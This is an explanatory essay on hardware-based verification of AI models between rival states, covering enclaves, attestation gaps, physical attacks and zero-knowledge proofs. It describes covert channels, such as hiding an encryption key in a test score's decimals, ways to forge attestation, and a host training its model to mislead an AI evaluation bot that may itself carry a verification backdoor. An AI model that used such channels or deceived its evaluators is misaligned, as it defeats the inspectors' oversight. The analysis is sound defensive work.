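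Eight of those chips have about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory between them, which is enough to run a trillion-weight model with room to spare. Fine-tuning all of the model's weights would take several servers, because training has to store several times as much data as running the model. The protection currently blocks the fast direct transfers that such jobs rely on. Inspectors could instead use lighter methods that train a small set of additional weights. These might fit on one server but might also reveal less of what the model can do. The hardware is nearly ready for questioning a very large protected model, but less ready for retraining one thoroughly.

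Yin and Wang found another gap in attestation. Protected chips can work in groups of one, two, four or eight, but the machine's operator controls the software that manages the connections between them and the routes it sets up, and attestation doesn't yet cover either.

### What can leak through a narrow opening

The host's worst fear is that someone will copy the weights out of the building, but the size of the file offers some protection if the connection is slow. A one-terabyte file (eight trillion bits) takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes, to copy at 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed in a data centre. At one megabit per second, it takes eight million seconds, or about 93 days. An inspector who controlled the slower connection for a whole five-day test could copy out about 54 gigabytes, roughly a twentieth of the file.

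The same speed limit gives the inspector's test material almost no protection. A thousand hacking tasks might take up five megabytes, which could leave through the slow connection in 40 seconds. A few hundred training examples would take less. The two sides therefore need to cap the total amount of data that leaves as well as its speed, and the cap on the total must be tiny to protect the test.

A score can smuggle things out too. A whole number from 0 to 100 carries less than seven bits of information. Ten decimal places add another 33, which a dishonest test program could fill with anything it liked. Eight such scores would be enough to carry out a 256-bit encryption key. If the inspector had recorded the encrypted weights on their way in, and its program could get hold of the right key, it would never need to copy the weights out. (A well-designed enclave keeps its keys away from the test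 program, but this is a good reason for the host to insist on a yes or no.)

The 2024 team also worried that when many chips share the work, the timing pattern of their messages could reveal how the developer built the model, even if nobody can read them. The team left that problem for later research.

### Whose chips, and whose building?

Intel, AMD and Nvidia, all American companies, made the protected processors in both pilots. A Chinese inspector would have to trust that none of them would help the US government fake an attestation, and a Chinese host would have to trust that the chips holding its weights had no backdoor. If the chips were Chinese, American inspectors and hosts would have the same worries. Trask and colleagues' guarantee depends on the chipmaker having no reason to collude with the chip's operator, and between rival states there is an obvious reason to do so.

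*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on checking AI agreements between hostile states, assumes that each side will trust only chips from its own country. According to the draft, states are unlikely to trust commercial suppliers to resist foreign governments, "let alone their own governments".

Physical attacks are the more immediate problem. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack that reads secrets from enclaves on the latest Intel and AMD processors. SecurityWeek reported that it also breaks the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips, which relies on those processors. Intel said in its response, *TEE.fail* (2025), that such attacks remain outside what its product is designed to stop, and AMD took the same position.

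*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) described another attack, which can interfere with protected machines from both companies. On Intel's version, it can also forge an attestation, so that a machine running the wrong software appears to be running the right software. The attacker needs only cheap equipment and one brief visit to the machine. The researchers mention that a government could compel this access. The Google pilot had used the same Intel technology, though nothing suggests that anyone attacked the pilot.

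A physical attack is unlikely when a company rents computers from a large cloud provider, but a host state guards the data centre itself and can keep the machine for as long as it wants. With a forged attestation, it could read the inspector's tasks, run a weaker model and return a signed result that looked valid. If the machine were in the inspector's country, the inspector could use the same kind of attack to try to steal the weights.

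An inspector could also connect to the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that attestation checks the software but does not establish where the machine is. A user can verify a genuine enclave and then unknowingly send data to a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The risk would be lower for inspectors who are physically next to the right machine.

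### Guards, bots and proofs

If an attack requires physical access to the machine, the two states can guard it together. Scher and Thiergart favour a jointly trusted data centre because inspectors can work freely there and change their plans without getting each new program approved. For a related kind of inspection, they mention inspectors who would live on site and have limited contact with their own country. They also warn that a trusted data centre doesn't by itself prove that the host has brought the right model.

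The working draft describes how such a building might operate without any chip that both sides trust. Cameras and guards would watch everyone who came near the machines, and sensors would listen for stray radio signals and sound. Computers from different makers would repeat the important calculations and compare answers. Only a short statement in an agreed form would leave the building. The draft's targets are for the whole system to cost less than a tenth of the hardware it monitors and to take weeks or months to install. Nobody has yet built the complete system.

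A guarded building is still vulnerable to physical theft. The slow connection, which would need 93 days to carry the weights, doesn't help if somebody walks out with a terabyte drive in a pocket. The host would want to search inspectors when they leave and destroy the storage afterwards.

An AI system could take the inspectors' place. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the two states might jointly build an "evaluations bot", which would have direct access to the weights, run repeated experiments and fine-tune the model as needed. It could adapt its tests without revealing them to either side. Afterwards the two states could erase the bot, whereas a human inspector would remember what they had seen.

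On paper, this is the only proposal that offers both adaptive testing and secrecy. But the bot would be only as good as the methods the two states were willing to teach it, and an inspector who gave it the best ones would have to trust that it would not leak them. Either state might also build in what Bucknall and colleagues call a "verification backdoor", which would let that state fake compliance. To rule that out, each side would have to test the bot for hidden behaviour, which is the same kind of problem the bot was supposed to solve. The host could also train its model to mislead the bot. A sensible trial would give the bot models with known hidden abilities and count how many of those abilities it found.

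Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, don't depend on trusting a chip. The host could run its model on its own machines and prove that a model with a certain fingerprint gave certain answers, without revealing the weights. The proof is mathematical, so the inspector can check it on its own computer.

Producing such a proof takes many times as much computing as running the model, and the multiple depends on the method and the model. Suppose, for illustration, that it is a thousand. A test that needs ten hours on one chip would then need 10,000 chip-hours to prove, or about ten hours on a thousand chips. A large state could supply that much computing for an occasional test, but it would struggle to do so for long hacking attempts on the largest models, repeated after each round of fine-tuning. The working draft treats these proofs as a backup, in case they mature.

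Whoever produces the proof normally also has to see everything that goes into the calculation, so the host would learn the inspector's tasks. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne found that two proposals to use these proofs in AI audits both assumed that the model's owner could see the whole audit. A proof also shows only that the host did the calculation correctly, so it can't show whether the prompts were strong enough to make the test useful.

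### How close is it?

People disagree about how ready secure hardware is mostly because they have different adversaries in mind. Trask and colleagues, who are thinking of developers and outside evaluators, say that the human work of legal agreements and code review has replaced hardware speed as the main obstacle. They plan to move on to clusters, and eventually would like checking an enclave to be as simple as looking for the lock icon in a web browser.

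In late 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that it would be one to four years before anyone could prove that the tested model matches the deployed one. They were unsure whether existing chips could ever be secure enough to use against a state, and thought that unfixable flaws could add several years to that estimate. Baker and colleagues judged in 2025 that, until research made substantial progress, states could probably get around verification features built into chips. They listed what is missing, including open, heavily tested security designs, their adoption in leading AI chips, and a way to check that a finished chip matches its design. The working draft's author doubts that anyone will be able to protect unguarded hardware from a highly capable state soon, "if ever".

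The attacks of 2025 and 2026 are evidence for the sceptics' view of the hardware, but the Google pilot supports the developers on everything else. States that want a test within a few years would do best to put the enclave inside a jointly guarded building, so that a cheat would have to defeat both the chip and the guards.

Two friendly institutes could run a useful next trial. They would put a password-locked open model in an enclave, let one of them fine-tune it with secret data, and measure how much of the hidden ability it recovered and how long the other institute took to approve the code.
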